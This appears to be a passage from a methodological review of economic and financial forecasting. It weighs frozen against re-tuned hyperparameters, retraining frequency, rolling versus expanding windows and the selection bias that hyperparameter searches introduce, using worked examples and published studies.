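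For example, suppose the variance ratio $\sigma^2/v$ is 240. The best shrinkage factor is 240/480, or 0.50, with 240 months of data and 780/1,020, or 0.76, with 780 months. If the penalty on the averaged loss is set to its best value at 240 months and never changed, the factor stays at 0.50 as the data accumulate. At 780 months, the squared estimation error is then about 39% above its minimum (0.00136 times the noise variance, compared with 0.00098). But the squared forecast error rises by only 0.04%, because it also includes the noise itself, which is about a thousand times larger than the estimation error. A test on a few hundred months could not detect so small a difference.

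With many predictors, these small losses add up. If 130 uncorrelated predictors each had a coefficient like this, the frozen penalty would raise the squared forecast error by about 4%. That example is optimistic about predictability, since the predictors together would explain about a third of the outcome's variance.

Validation also reduces the problem, because the researcher chooses the penalty over a range of sample sizes. In the 600-month example, the sample grows from 240 to 419 months during validation. If the penalty on the averaged loss suits the midpoint, about 330 months, the estimation error in the middle of the test, at 510 months, is only about 5% above the minimum.

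The lasso penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Its penalty must be large enough to exclude predictors that have no true effect but happen to correlate with the noise. For one such predictor, the average product with the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The largest of $p$ such averages is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log p/n}$. The best penalty on the averaged loss is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$, so it falls more slowly than the ridge penalty as $n$ grows. As the sample grows from 240 to 780 months, it should fall by about 45%, while the equivalent penalty on the summed loss should rise by about 80%, so neither should stay fixed.

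Goulet Coulombe and colleagues add their ridge and lasso penalties to a summed loss, while Gu and colleagues add theirs to an averaged one. In Gu and colleagues' stock study, the training sample grows from 18 to 47 years. If the information in it grew at the same rate, the best ridge penalty would fall by about 62% over the test period and the best lasso penalty by about 38%. Annual re-tuning allows for such a fall, but a penalty frozen in 1986 would not. Chi and colleagues freeze a ridge-type penalty on a summed loss, which needs no adjustment as the sample grows. Their loss is not squared error, but the argument holds approximately for a linear model and a large sample.

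Sample size alone is therefore a weak reason to re-tune. A researcher can fix a formula, such as a lasso penalty proportional to $\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$, and the penalty will adjust with every new month of data. But such a formula doesn't account for changes in the variance ratio, for example when predictors lose their power or outcomes become more volatile. Re-tuning could respond to these changes if the validation data revealed them in time.

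### How the chosen settings changed in practice

In the stock study, the selected complexity changed a good deal over thirty years. The elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, typically kept fewer than five predictors during the first ten years of the test and between 20 and 40 after 2000. This is imperfect evidence that the penalty changed, since more predictors can also enter under a fixed penalty as data accumulate. Partial least squares gives more direct evidence because it condenses the predictors into a few combinations, and the number of combinations is the hyperparameter. For much of the early test period, validation found no combination reliable enough to include, so a researcher who froze that choice would have kept forecasting without any predictors. Later, validation settled on three to six combinations.

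Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tracked the size of their linear models, which combine past values of the target with a few common factors drawn from about 130 monthly series. For industrial production and unemployment, the chosen models grew over time under every selection method. A growing sample would explain that pattern, because more data support more coefficients, but it would not explain the pattern in the other series. For inflation, the selection methods picked large models in the 1980s and again after 2005, and for housing starts the models have become smaller since the 2000s.

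The clearest gain from changing the specification is in the inflation study, and it comes from switching the type of model. Before 2020, the model that used only past inflation was more accurate at every horizon than the one that used individual prices. After 2020, the price-based model was more accurate at almost every horizon. A researcher who chose the more accurate model at the end of 2019 and never revisited the choice would have used the weaker one through the inflation of 2021 and 2022.

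Chen and colleagues combined these two forecasts with a third, based on macroeconomic data. Each month, their method lowers the weight of each forecast according to its latest error. It also redistributes 2% of the total weight equally, so a forecast that has done badly can regain weight. The combination was about as accurate as the past-inflation model before 2020 and more accurate at all 24 horizons afterwards.

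The rule for combining the forecasts, including its speed of adjustment, stayed fixed throughout. The result supports adapting the mix of models when their relative accuracy changes sharply, but it comes from a single episode and does not show that monthly tuning of the trees' settings helped. Chen and colleagues report that coarser or shifted grids of candidates changed the average error by no more than about 1%, so the exact list of settings mattered little, although each list may still have contained a good one.

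A direct test of re-tuning would run one model twice, with the same candidate settings and test months, and re-tune it in only one of the runs. The comparisons in these studies also change something else. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, which covers 29 large US companies, re-tunes the penalised regressions and boosted trees on a rolling window, but runs random forests at default settings and estimates the neural networks' weights only once.

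With the full set of predictors, the untuned forests had an average squared error 9.9% below that of the standard regression on past volatility, and the best networks about 11% below. The re-tuned elastic net was 8.4% below, and the re-tuned boosted trees 3.8%. The models that were not re-tuned did best, but they were also different kinds of model from the re-tuned ones, and the researchers call the gap between the forests and the elastic net marginal. The test covers only 847 trading days, a little over three years, which gives fixed hyperparameters little time to become outdated.

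### Which past data should choose the settings

A researcher who re-tunes must also choose a validation method, and Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compare two. The time-ordered method trains each candidate on earlier data and scores it on the latest quarter of the sample. Five-fold cross-validation splits all the past data into five parts and scores each candidate on every part in turn, after training it on the other four.

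Cross-validation is an unfair measure of forecast accuracy on such data, but here it only chooses the hyperparameters, using data that end at the forecast origin. The forecasts are then scored on the months after that origin, so the final score contains no look-ahead.

To isolate the effect of each choice, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues convert every squared forecast error into a kind of R-squared. They then regress these on indicators for the feature, comparing only forecasts of the same variable, horizon and month. The coefficient is the number of percentage points of R-squared the feature adds when the rest of the model stays the same.

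For the standard linear models, the baseline is the Bayesian information criterion, which trades fit against the number of coefficients. Five-fold cross-validation did almost as well, scoring 0.04 points lower. Time-ordered validation scored 1.35 points lower, with a standard error of 0.80. Its shortfall was statistically significant among models with few predictors (1.26 points) and among models with many (1.44 points). Using non-linear models had a much larger effect, with gains of as much as 23 points.

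Across the models that need cross-validation, the five-fold method did at least as well on average as time-ordered validation for nearly every variable and horizon. Time-ordered validation fell behind mostly in recessions, when forecasting industrial production, unemployment and the gap between long and short interest rates. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that smaller models tend to do better in expansions and larger ones in recessions. A method that uses only recent data will choose a small model late in an expansion and still be using it when the recession starts. Five-fold cross-validation averages over the whole past, including earlier recessions.

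This finding weakens the simple argument that re-tuning keeps a model up to date. Tuning on recent data assumes that the next few months will resemble the last few years, and that assumption fails at the turning points that matter most to a forecaster. The length of the validation window therefore matters. In post-war US data, a twelve-year window always includes part of a recession, because no expansion has lasted that long, while a 48-month window often includes none. Chen and colleagues wanted to rely on recent errors because the behaviour of inflation had changed, and such errors are more useful after a lasting change than before a brief one.

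The advantage of five-fold cross-validation for tuning does not contradict Cerqueira and colleagues, who found that time-ordered methods gave the most accurate estimates of error on series that change over time. Tuning depends only on how a method ranks the candidates, and a method can rank them correctly even if it underestimates every candidate's error by a similar amount.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation is justified only when forecast errors are uncorrelated over time. Twelve-month forecasts rarely meet this condition because adjacent targets share eleven months. In their results, five-fold cross-validation still did at least as well on average at that horizon. But they studied five US series, and their explanation depends on business cycles, so the result may not hold for series that change permanently.

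### Selection noise

Supporters of a fixed specification reply that re-tuning adds noise, because each new choice may reflect chance differences between candidates. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that the size of the chosen model changed more erratically with time-ordered validation than with five-fold cross-validation.

Re-tuning adds less noise when the validation record is longer. Suppose one setting is truly better than another, and the monthly difference in their losses has a mean equal to a tenth of its standard deviation. If the months are independent, a comparison over 48 months picks the worse setting about 24% of the time, compared with about 9% over 180 months and 3% over 360 months.

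In the 600-month example, a researcher who chooses once at month 420 takes the 180-month risk of 9%. For a researcher who re-tunes each month on all the losses so far, the risk starts at 9% and falls to about 3% by the end of the test. If conditions are stable, re-tuning on a growing record therefore involves less selection noise than choosing once. Re-tuning on only the latest 48 months involves more, but it responds faster when conditions change. With 100 candidates instead of two, some inferior setting is more likely to have a lucky run, whichever design the researcher uses.

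Researchers can also limit how far the settings move. In a variant of their method for combining forecasts, Chen and colleagues re-select how fast the weights adjust. Over 60 months, they compare only the current value and its two neighbours on a grid of 21 candidates, and they keep the current value in a tie. The same rule would work for a penalty or a tree depth. It prevents large jumps after a few unusual months, but the model may take many months to reach a distant setting that has become better.

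### Which model a re-tuned score describes

The other objection is that the score from a re-tuned forecast does not show whether a particular penalty works. In the 600-month example, monthly re-tuning could use up to 100 different settings over the test, and the average loss measures the procedure that chose among them. That procedure is the right thing to evaluate for a forecaster who intends to keep re-tuning. An economist who wants to know whether unemployment forecasts need strong shrinkage learns more from a score at a fixed setting. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues show that researchers can still answer questions of this kind with re-tuned procedures if the procedures differ in only one feature and there are many targets to average over.

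Re-tuning also leaves the two-year interval, the 48-month validation window and the grid of 49 candidates fixed, and a researcher could choose these badly or with knowledge of the test results.

A researcher who stores the forecasts can report both designs without training another model. In the 600-month example, the 36,000 stored forecasts already include those through month 600 from whichever candidate was best at month 420. The researcher can therefore score the frozen setting and the re-tuned procedure on the same 180 months and list the setting in use at each date beside the two results.

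## The case for retraining less often or dropping old data

An expanding-window test normally retrains the model at every forecast origin on all the data to date. Retraining this often takes computing time and may hardly change the forecasts. Keeping all the data is also a drawback after a lasting change in the economy, because most of a long training sample then describes conditions that no longer hold.

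### What frequent retraining adds

If the economy is stable, retraining helps only because more data make the weights more precise. For a linear regression with ten coefficients, estimation noise raises the expected squared forecast error by about $10/n$ of the noise variance, where $n$ is the number of training months, or 4.2% with 240 months and 1.7% with 599. In the earlier example of 600 months, a researcher who retrained once a year would use weights that were on average five and a half months out of date. This would raise the squared error by only about 0.1% even for the earliest forecasts, when the sample is smallest. Never retraining after month 240 would raise it by about 1.6% on average over the 360 forecasts.

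Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured the effect of retraining less often on data from two retail forecasting competitions. Zanotti used 28,298 of the daily series of Walmart product sales in M5 and 15,053 weekly series from 46 retailers in VN1. Every model was global, meaning that Zanotti trained one set of weights on all the series in a dataset. The ten models were a linear regression, four kinds of tree ensemble and five neural networks, but two of the ten were too slow to run on M5.

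The training window expanded while the hyperparameters, taken from leading competition entries or software defaults, stayed fixed. Only the retraining interval varied, from 7 to 364 days on M5 and from 1 to 52 weeks on VN1. The test lasted one year, so at the longest interval each model was trained only once.

For point forecasts (a single number for each date), accuracy stayed almost the same on M5 as the retraining interval grew, and on VN1 it often improved. Even without retraining, the error rose by less than 5%. Probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of quantiles, were more sensitive to the interval. On M5 their loss increased steadily as the interval grew, though by no more than 5–6%. On VN1 it fell at first and began to rise at intervals of around four weeks.

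Zanotti also looked for the retraining interval that gave each series its lowest error. For point forecasts, the best interval was typically 3 to 4 weeks on M5 and 8 to 10 weeks on VN1. For probabilistic forecasts, it was about 2 weeks on M5 and 4 weeks on VN1. These figures are less precise than they look, because Zanotti picked the best of ten intervals from the test results, and when the ten errors are nearly equal, which one is lowest depends largely on chance. The reduction in computing time is much clearer, with monthly retraining often taking about 75% less time than weekly retraining.

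A second study by the same author, Zanotti (2025), *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, adds 2,557 daily series from the M4 competition, which cover finance, industry and other fields. It asks how much forecasts for the same date change from one origin to the next. A shop that has already ordered stock may prefer a forecast that does not jump around. For point forecasts, the measure is the symmetric mean absolute percentage change. For each date that two successive origins both cover, it expresses the absolute difference between the two forecasts as a percentage of their average size, and then averages these percentages over the dates. A forecast that moves from 100 to 110 contributes about 9.5 to the average. (The paper's formula has a minus sign in the denominator where the sizes of the two forecasts should be added, evidently by mistake, since an unchanged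 forecast would then require division by zero.)

For probabilistic forecasts, Zanotti proposes the scaled multi-quantile change, which applies the pinball loss to the difference between successive quantile forecasts. This is a questionable measure of stability because the pinball loss is asymmetric, so lowering a 95% quantile counts 19 times as much as raising it by the same amount.

Point forecasts became more stable with less frequent retraining, and their accuracy again changed by less than 5%. Retraining less often hardly changed the stability of probabilistic forecasts on daily data, and its effect on weekly data varied by model. Zanotti recommends retraining every 21 to 30 days for daily data and at intervals of up to 8 weeks for weekly data.

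### From thousands of series to one

These results are weaker evidence about a single macroeconomic series. The first M5 training set has at least 20 million rows (28,298 series of 730 days or more), so the model's weights are already precise and another month of sales adds little. A model of US unemployment may start with 240 observations. The retail tests also cover only one year, and Zanotti describes demand patterns in that year as stable. In a macroeconomic test from 2000 to 2024, a model that was never retrained would end with weights 25 years old.

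It is also unclear how to convert the recommended intervals to other data frequencies. On a daily series, 21 days is both three weeks and 21 observations. On monthly data, keeping the three weeks would mean retraining every month, while keeping the 21 observations would mean retraining every 21 months.

The second study includes a comparison closer to the macroeconomic case, in which Zanotti fitted two classical methods, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, to each series separately. As retraining became less frequent, their accuracy declined steadily, while their forecasts became more stable. Zanotti's explanation is that a global model is less sensitive to updates in any one series because it learns from many.

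The classical methods ran in automatic versions, which choose the form of the model as well as its parameters, so the decline could come from outdated parameters, an outdated form or both. Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) separate the two causes in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*. They used large sets of monthly and daily series and tried schedules that ranged from choosing everything again at each review to changing nothing. Intermediate schedules, which re-estimated some parameters but did not always choose the form again, were at least as accurate as full updating and took much less computation. These results directly support re-estimating the weights under a fixed specification, at least for simple models of single series.

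### How slowly an expanding window reacts to a break

The stronger reason to retrain is that the economy changes, but an expanding window responds to change slowly. If the relation between predictors and outcome shifts after 480 months of data, then two years later only 24 of the expanding window's 504 months, or 4.8%, come from after the break. In a 120-month rolling window, the share is 20%. The expanding window takes ten years to reach that share and forty years to reach half, while the rolling window contains only post-break data once ten years have passed.

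Both windows adapt to the break even more slowly at longer horizons. For twelve-month forecasts, only 12 training pairs have both their predictors and their outcome after the break, or 2.4% of the pairs in the expanding window and 11% of those in the rolling one.

Dropping old data removes bias but leaves a smaller and noisier sample. The simplest case is a forecast that equals the average of the training data. Let the true average shift by $\Delta$ at the break, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise, and let $w$ be the share of post-break data in a window of $n$ months. The expected squared error of the estimated average is

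$$E(\hat\mu-\mu)^2=(1-w)^2\Delta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The first term is the bias from old data and the second is the noise from having few observations. Adding the noise in the outcome itself gives the squared forecast error, shown here as a multiple of $\sigma^2$.

| Training data 24 months after the break | Share of new data | Error if nothing shifted | Error after a shift of $0.5\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
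| Expanding, 504 months | 4.8% | 1.002 | 1.229 |
| Rolling, 120 months | 20% | 1.008 | 1.168 |
| Latest 24 months only | 100% | 1.042 | 1.042 |

The rolling window beats the expanding one when the shift is larger than about $0.15\sigma$, and using only the 24 new months is best when it is larger than about $0.23\sigma$. But the average of 24 months has a standard error of about $0.20\sigma$, so a forecaster could not reliably tell a shift of that size from chance. The forecaster would also have to know when the break happened.

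A short window raises the error of flexible models more because they have more parameters to estimate. With ten coefficients and no break, the rolling window's squared error is 6–7% higher than the expanding window's, and the 24-month window's is more than a third higher. Chi and colleagues mention a rolling window as an alternative to their expanding one. With their 130 predictors, a 120-month window would contain fewer observations than the model has coefficients, so the forecasts would depend heavily on the penalty.

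With a frozen specification, a rolling window has the advantage that a fixed penalty stays suited to the sample size. The best penalty on an averaged loss falls as the sample grows, but a rolling sample stays the same size. The researcher has to choose the window length, though, and that setting can also go out of date. Some significance tests also require a rolling window.

### Choosing the length of the window

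Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, works out the same trade-off for regressions on common factors estimated from many series. For a window of $R$ months out of $T$, with factors estimated from $N$ series, the squared error due to estimation is of the order

$$\frac{1}{R}+\frac{1}{N}+\frac{R^2}{T^2}.$$

The first term is small-sample noise, the second is the error from estimating the factors, and the third is the bias from old data when the coefficients drift smoothly. Minimising the sum of the first and third terms gives a window proportional to $T^{2/3}$, so if the sample is eight times as long, the window should be four times as long. If the researcher uses all the data, $R$ equals $T$ and the third term does not shrink as the sample grows.

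Djogbenou proposes a rule that picks $R$ from data available at the forecast origin and tests it on simulated series. With 500 periods, 100 series and no change in the coefficients, the rule's root mean squared error matched that of the full sample. The rule's error was 56% lower than the full sample's when the coefficients changed abruptly halfway through, and 49% lower when they changed gradually.

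However, the simulated changes were very large. In the abrupt case, the effect of the factor tripled and the intercept rose from 1 to 5, while the noise had a standard deviation of 1. The model also had half the sample to learn from after the break. The shortest window allowed in the simulations grows with the sample and would be about 145 months for a 504-month sample, so the rule could not have used only the 24 months after the break in the example above.

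### Studies that ran both windows

Differences are smaller and less consistent in real data. Singh and colleagues tested their models of US bond yields with an expanding window and with a rolling window of about four years, retraining every five business days in both cases. For forecasts 15 business days ahead, all three tree ensembles did better with the expanding window. LightGBM, for example, had a root mean squared error of 0.143 percentage points with the expanding window and 0.162 with the rolling window for the one-year yield, and 0.165 and 0.181 for the ten-year yield.

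For ARIMA, which has few parameters, the rolling and expanding windows performed almost equally well. The neural networks followed no common pattern. A recurrent network did better with the rolling window when the researchers first made the yields stationary, and with the expanding window otherwise.

The expanding models also had more data for tuning after the first block of years, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of estimating the weights on more data. With either window, LightGBM's error for the one-year bond stayed above 0.136, the error from repeating the last yield.

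The choice of window mattered even less for US inflation. Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026), in *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, ran the same penalised models with both windows. The conclusions were identical for the period before the COVID-19 pandemic and differed only slightly afterwards.

*Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study of Singapore's GDP, estimates the weights on an expanding window because distant data may still contain useful structural signals. It adjusts the settings to recent errors, using a rolling validation window of 12 quarters.

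### Weighting old data instead of dropping it

A rolling window gives each observation a weight of one or zero, but a researcher can also let the weight decline gradually. Suppose each month counts 1% less than the month after it. In the example of a break after 480 months, the 24 new months would then have 22% of the total weight, slightly more than in the 120-month window. The estimate would also be less noisy than the rolling-window estimate, about as noisy as an unweighted average of 197 months. Ten years after the break, however, the old data would still have about 30% of the weight, while the rolling window would contain none of it.

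It is sometimes better to weight past data by economic conditions than by age. Artemova, Blasques and colleagues (2025), in *On the use of flexible rolling-window estimation and forecasting*, forecast US industrial production from January 2008 to June 2009, during the global recession. They weighted past recession months differently from other months and chose the relative weight by validation on 2000–2007. In one typical case, a recession month counted 11 times as much as a month of expansion.

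With training data from 1950 to 1999, this weighting cut the root mean squared error of a simple autoregression (a regression on the series' own last value) by 8% one month ahead and 19% three months ahead. It also beat a single rolling window of optimised length, by 12% and 14%. When the training data started in 1975, the one-month error was 12% higher than without weighting, but the difference was not statistically significant. The shorter sample has 33 recession months, compared with 85 in the longer one, which suggests that data from the recessions of the 1950s and 1960s were still useful in 2008.

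That evidence comes from 18 months of a single recession. A forecaster could have used the method only after recognising that a recession had begun, and official recession dates appear with a long delay. For the expansion of 2002–2007, validation put all the weight on expansion months, and the gain was at most about 3%.

During the pandemic, declining weights were more useful after a lasting change than after a brief one. For a daily index of US economic policy uncertainty, which jumped in March 2020, declining weights cut the error by 24% compared with equal weights. A rolling window of optimised length did equally well. For a weekly index of economic activity that fell sharply and soon began to recover, declining weights cut the error by 2%, which was not statistically significant.

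### What "re-estimated" means in a comparison

A study may describe its models as "re-estimated" or "updated" whether the researcher retrained them monthly, yearly or not at all after the first fit. The update function described in Nixtla's *Incremental forecasting*, a documentation page for a library that Zanotti used, appends new observations and recalculates the predictors but leaves the learned parameters unchanged. Its forecasts apply old weights to the latest data, as under the fixed scheme.

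A comparison becomes uneven when some models are retrained more often than others. Audrino and Chassot (2024), in *HARd to Beat*, examine this problem for the daily volatility of 1,445 US stocks. Their benchmark, the HAR model, is a linear regression on average volatility over the past day, week and month. Its accuracy fell substantially when they re-estimated it every two or five days instead of daily. They argue that earlier work by Zhang and colleagues disadvantaged the benchmark by retraining it only every 250 days, as often as the machine-learning models.

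This effect is surprisingly large. With a window of about 630 days, skipping one day of retraining leaves out one observation in 630, which can hardly move four coefficients. The loss would be easier to understand if the forecasts between retraining dates had also used older predictors, which would have lengthened the forecast horizon. Audrino and Chassot describe the interval only as the frequency of re-estimation. A study should therefore report how often it updates the inputs as well as the weights.

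The comparison by Audrino and Chassot is itself uneven, in the opposite direction, because they retrained the HAR model every day of the test, from January 2022 to November 2023, but trained the machine-learning models only once, on data from 2016 to 2020. By the end, those models' weights were almost three years old. The average squared error was 0.425 for the HAR model, 0.432 for the lasso, 0.451 for random forests and 0.559 for the neural network. Some of that gap may come from outdated weights, but it is impossible to tell how much from this design.

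Audrino and Chassot trained these models only once because repeating the tuning and training every day would have taken roughly 460 times as long. They could have kept the chosen hyperparameters and re-estimated only the weights, perhaps once a month, which would have required 23 fits per stock for each model. Zanotti's results suggest that a monthly schedule might have been enough for the larger models, though Zanotti's retail models learned from many series at once.

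The study of bond yields by Singh and colleagues has the most uneven schedule. They retrained ARIMA every five business days but never fitted TimeGPT, a network that its developer had already trained on many other series, to the yields. TimeGPT still had the lowest error of the deep-learning models, although ARIMA beat it. The study did not test how TimeGPT would have done with training on yields.

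Retraining every model on the same dates would remove this source of unevenness, and retraining less often can make that computationally feasible. In the 600-month example with 100 candidate settings, retraining every candidate once a year through the validation and test periods takes 3,000 fits, about a sixth as many as the frozen design requires with monthly retraining.

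## What searching for a specification on early data does to the result

A frozen specification is the one that scored best in a search on early forecasts, however often the weights are re-estimated. Its validation score overstates its accuracy because the researcher picked it partly for its luck on those forecasts. The later test scores don't have this bias, but they measure a specification chosen for early conditions. If the researcher sees the test results and then searches again, the test scores will also overstate accuracy.

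### Why the winner's validation score is too good

A validation score averages a limited number of monthly losses, so it mixes a setting's true accuracy with chance. Suppose $n$ settings are equally accurate, and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed noise. The best of them then looks better than it is by an expected

$$E_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

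standard deviations of that noise, where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a lower value. The mathematician John D. Cook evaluates this integral numerically. The power $n-1$ appears because all the other settings must score worse than the winner, and the factor $n$ because any of the settings could be the winner. For 100 settings, $E_n$ is about 2.5.

Scores in a real grid are correlated because every candidate forecasts the same months. If each pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected lead falls to $\sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_n$. The shared part of the noise raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't change the differences between them.

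Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, simulated the search on random daily returns, which no trading strategy could predict. Each of 1,000 simulated researchers tried a number of strategies, kept the one with the most extreme t-statistic (the average return divided by its standard error), and measured it again on later data. The sample had 2,520 days, or about ten years of trading. The table compares these results with the formula's values.

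| Candidates | Expected lead, independent scores | Expected lead, correlation 0.9 | Winner's t-statistic in the search | Same strategy on later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 | 1.90 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.79 | 2.79 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.02 | 3.48 | 0.80 |

The simulated figures are higher than the formula's because Nikolopoulos ignored the sign of the t-statistic, so a strategy that reliably loses counts as much as one that reliably wins. This roughly doubles the effective number of candidates. It is also why a single worthless strategy scores about 0.8 instead of zero. With 100 candidates, the highest-scoring strategy passed the usual significance threshold of 1.96 in 99.9% of the simulations.

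In the earlier example of 600 months, suppose that all 20 penalty strengths truly reduce loss by 5% relative to the benchmark. Each cut is estimated in validation with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the scores have a correlation of 0.9. The best of the 20 scores is expected to exceed the true cut by 1.87 standard errors if the scores are independent, and by 0.59 at this correlation. The winner's expected cut is therefore about 7.4% in validation but 5% in the test.

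A search is still worth doing when the settings differ in accuracy. If true accuracy varies across independent settings as much as the noise does, then on average half of the winner's lead over the mean setting is real. With 100 settings, the winner would lead by about 3.5 standard deviations of the noise in the search and by about 1.8 on new data.

### Counting correlated trials

Researchers sometimes summarise a correlated search by an effective number of independent trials. Nikolopoulos computes it as

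$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K^2}{\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^2},$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the scores of candidates $i$ and $j$. It equals $K$ when the scores are independent and 1 when they are identical. When the candidates formed clusters of near-copies, this number predicted the winner's inflated score well.

$K_{\text{eff}}$ is a poor guide to an ordinary hyperparameter grid, though. If every pair of candidates has the same correlation $\rho$, $K_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho^2$, however large the grid, while the best candidate's expected lead keeps growing. In one of the simulations, 1,000 candidates with a correlation of 0.9 counted as only 1.24 effective trials, yet the best candidate's t-statistic averaged 1.82, more than twice the average for a single worthless strategy.

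Nikolopoulos found the same problem when tuning real algorithms on random returns. A search over 400 settings of the elastic net had an effective number of 1.73, but the winner still passed the 1.96 threshold 36% of the time. For 400 settings of boosted trees, the effective number was 2.93 and the winner passed 88% of the time. On later data, both winners passed about 5% of the time, the expected rate when there is nothing to predict.

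### What the test period inherits

The later t-statistics in the table stay near 0.8 no matter how many candidates the researcher tried. Once the choice is final, the chosen specification can be tested on new data like any other fixed specification, with no correction for the size of the search.

This holds if luck in the validation period is unrelated to luck in the test period. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) describe an exception in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*. When a series has memory, so that unusual gains tend to reverse, a strategy chosen for its past gains has an expected return afterwards that is negative rather than zero.

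The test uses the specification chosen on early data, which may be a bad one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often a longer search leads to a worse setting. They reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs, tracking the best setting found so far in each search and checking its error on separate test data. They call it overtuning when the final setting has a higher test error than one that ranked best earlier in the search.

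Schneider and colleagues set aside the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved on the first setting tried. They found no overtuning in about 60% of the remaining runs, but in about 10% of them the setting finally selected did worse than the first. In a closer analysis of 14,400 runs, the odds of overtuning were three to five times as high for boosted trees and neural networks as for the elastic net. The odds were about half as high with 5,000 observations as with 500, and a macroeconomic study usually has fewer than 1,000 months of data.

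Those datasets were not time series, and the test data resembled the validation data. The results therefore measure only the harm from noise. In economic forecasting, conditions also change, and the best type of model, like the best penalty, can change as the sample grows.

*Diversification Across Predictors* (2026), a study of stock returns, gives a simple explanation of why the more accurate model can depend on the length of the sample. A linear model has little estimation noise but misses any non-linear part of the relation, however long the sample. A neural network can capture that part, but its estimation noise is of the order $p\sigma^2/T$, where $p$ is its effective number of parameters, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $T$ the length of the sample. If the missed part has variance $b^2$, the network becomes more accurate once $T$ exceeds roughly $p\sigma^2/b^2$.

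If the network has ten effective parameters and the part the linear model misses is worth 2% of the noise variance, the network becomes more accurate at 500 months. During validation in the 600-month example, the network's extra error falls from 4.2% to 2.4% of the noise variance while the linear model's stays at 2%, so a researcher who could measure accuracy perfectly would freeze the linear model. Over the test period the network's extra error averages about 2%, so the test would show almost no loss of accuracy from freezing. By month 600 the network is ahead and its lead is growing, so a forecaster who relied on the test would go on using the less accurate model.

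*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) gives a bound on prediction error that includes estimation noise, outdated data and the error from a model that is too simple for the relation. A longer window reduces estimation noise but brings in more outdated data, and it does not reduce the error from a model that is too simple. If the specification is frozen, new data therefore cannot repair a model that was too simple when the researcher chose it.

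The choice of specification also depends on which settings the grid includes. Lis and colleagues tuned volatility models on about one year of data, comparing boosted trees with maximum depths of four, six and eight. Even a tree of depth four can split the data into 16 groups, which is a lot for a first training set of 41 days. The grid had no trees with only one or two levels of splits, so the search could not have chosen them.

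### Returning to the grid after the test

Tuning again after a disappointing test biases the second score, as Hofman and colleagues warn. The 600-month example shows roughly how large the bias can be. If the researcher scores five of the penalties on the test period and all five truly cut the loss by 5%, with the same standard error and correlation as before, the best of them will appear to cut it by about 6.5%. The test period has then become a second validation period, so the researcher no longer has a test period.

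Repeated testing does not always do this much damage. Schneider and colleagues cite a large study of Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, which found little overfitting even though contestants had scored many models on the same public test data. But contests often have thousands of test cases, so their scores are much less noisy than those from a macroeconomic test with 180 or 300 monthly forecasts.

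The damage is also hard to undo, because only months after the last grid search played no part in choosing the specification. A researcher would have to wait fifteen years for another 180 such months.

### How much the choices matter for stock returns

In the abstract of a talk on US stock returns called *Overhyped?*, the economist Allan Timmermann reports that some hyperparameter choices "virtually guarantee good out-of-sample return forecasts" and others lock in poor ones. Time-series validation does not remove this problem, because the result still depends on the range of values the researcher chose to search. Timmermann adds that many studies do not explain how they set their hyperparameters. The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, but choosing hyperparameters is the first step in a design that keeps the specification fixed.

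Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach (2024), in *Design Choices, Machine Learning, And The Cross-section Of Stock Returns*, measured the effects of a wider set of decisions. They varied seven, including the algorithm, the target, the choice of predictors and the training window, and trained a model for each of the 1,056 combinations. Each month from 1987 to 2021, they used each model's forecasts to buy the tenth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sell the tenth with the lowest.

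The average return ranged from 0.13% to 1.98% a month. One dollar invested in 1987 would have become $0.94 under the worst design and $2,652 under the best. These returns are hypothetical and before trading costs, according to *Better by design*, a summary by Robeco, the asset manager that employs Hanauer.

Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach compare this variation with ordinary statistical uncertainty using the non-standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies across reasonable research designs. The standard error measures how much it would vary across samples under a single design. In their study the non-standard error was 1.59 times the standard error. If the two sources of uncertainty were independent, an error margin that allowed for both would be about 1.9 times as wide as the usual one.

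That ratio depends on which designs are on the list. Some of the 1,056 combinations are less sensible than others, and a list with fewer poor options would produce less variation. Most of the seven decisions are research design choices that an ordinary hyperparameter search would leave unchanged, so a study's result can depend heavily on its choice of target variable even if it tunes its penalty carefully.

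The training window was among the five most influential decisions. According to Quantpedia's *Design Choices in ML and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, an account of the study on an investment-research site, models with an expanding window earned 0.20 percentage points a month more than those with a rolling window, or about 2.4 points a year. Using an expanding window was also one of the conditions under which non-linear models clearly beat linear ones. This supports using an expanding window when each month supplies about 2,000 stocks, but the result may not carry over to a single series. It also doesn't test whether a frozen specification would beat a re-tuned one.

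The third study, by Lalwani, Meshram and Jindal, compared 1,152 strategies and focused more on which stocks to include and how to weight them. According to Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach, its ratio of non-standard to standard error was 1.99 for one type of portfolio. Excluding the smallest companies and weighting stocks by market value reduced the variation, but the non-standard errors were still about as large as the standard errors.

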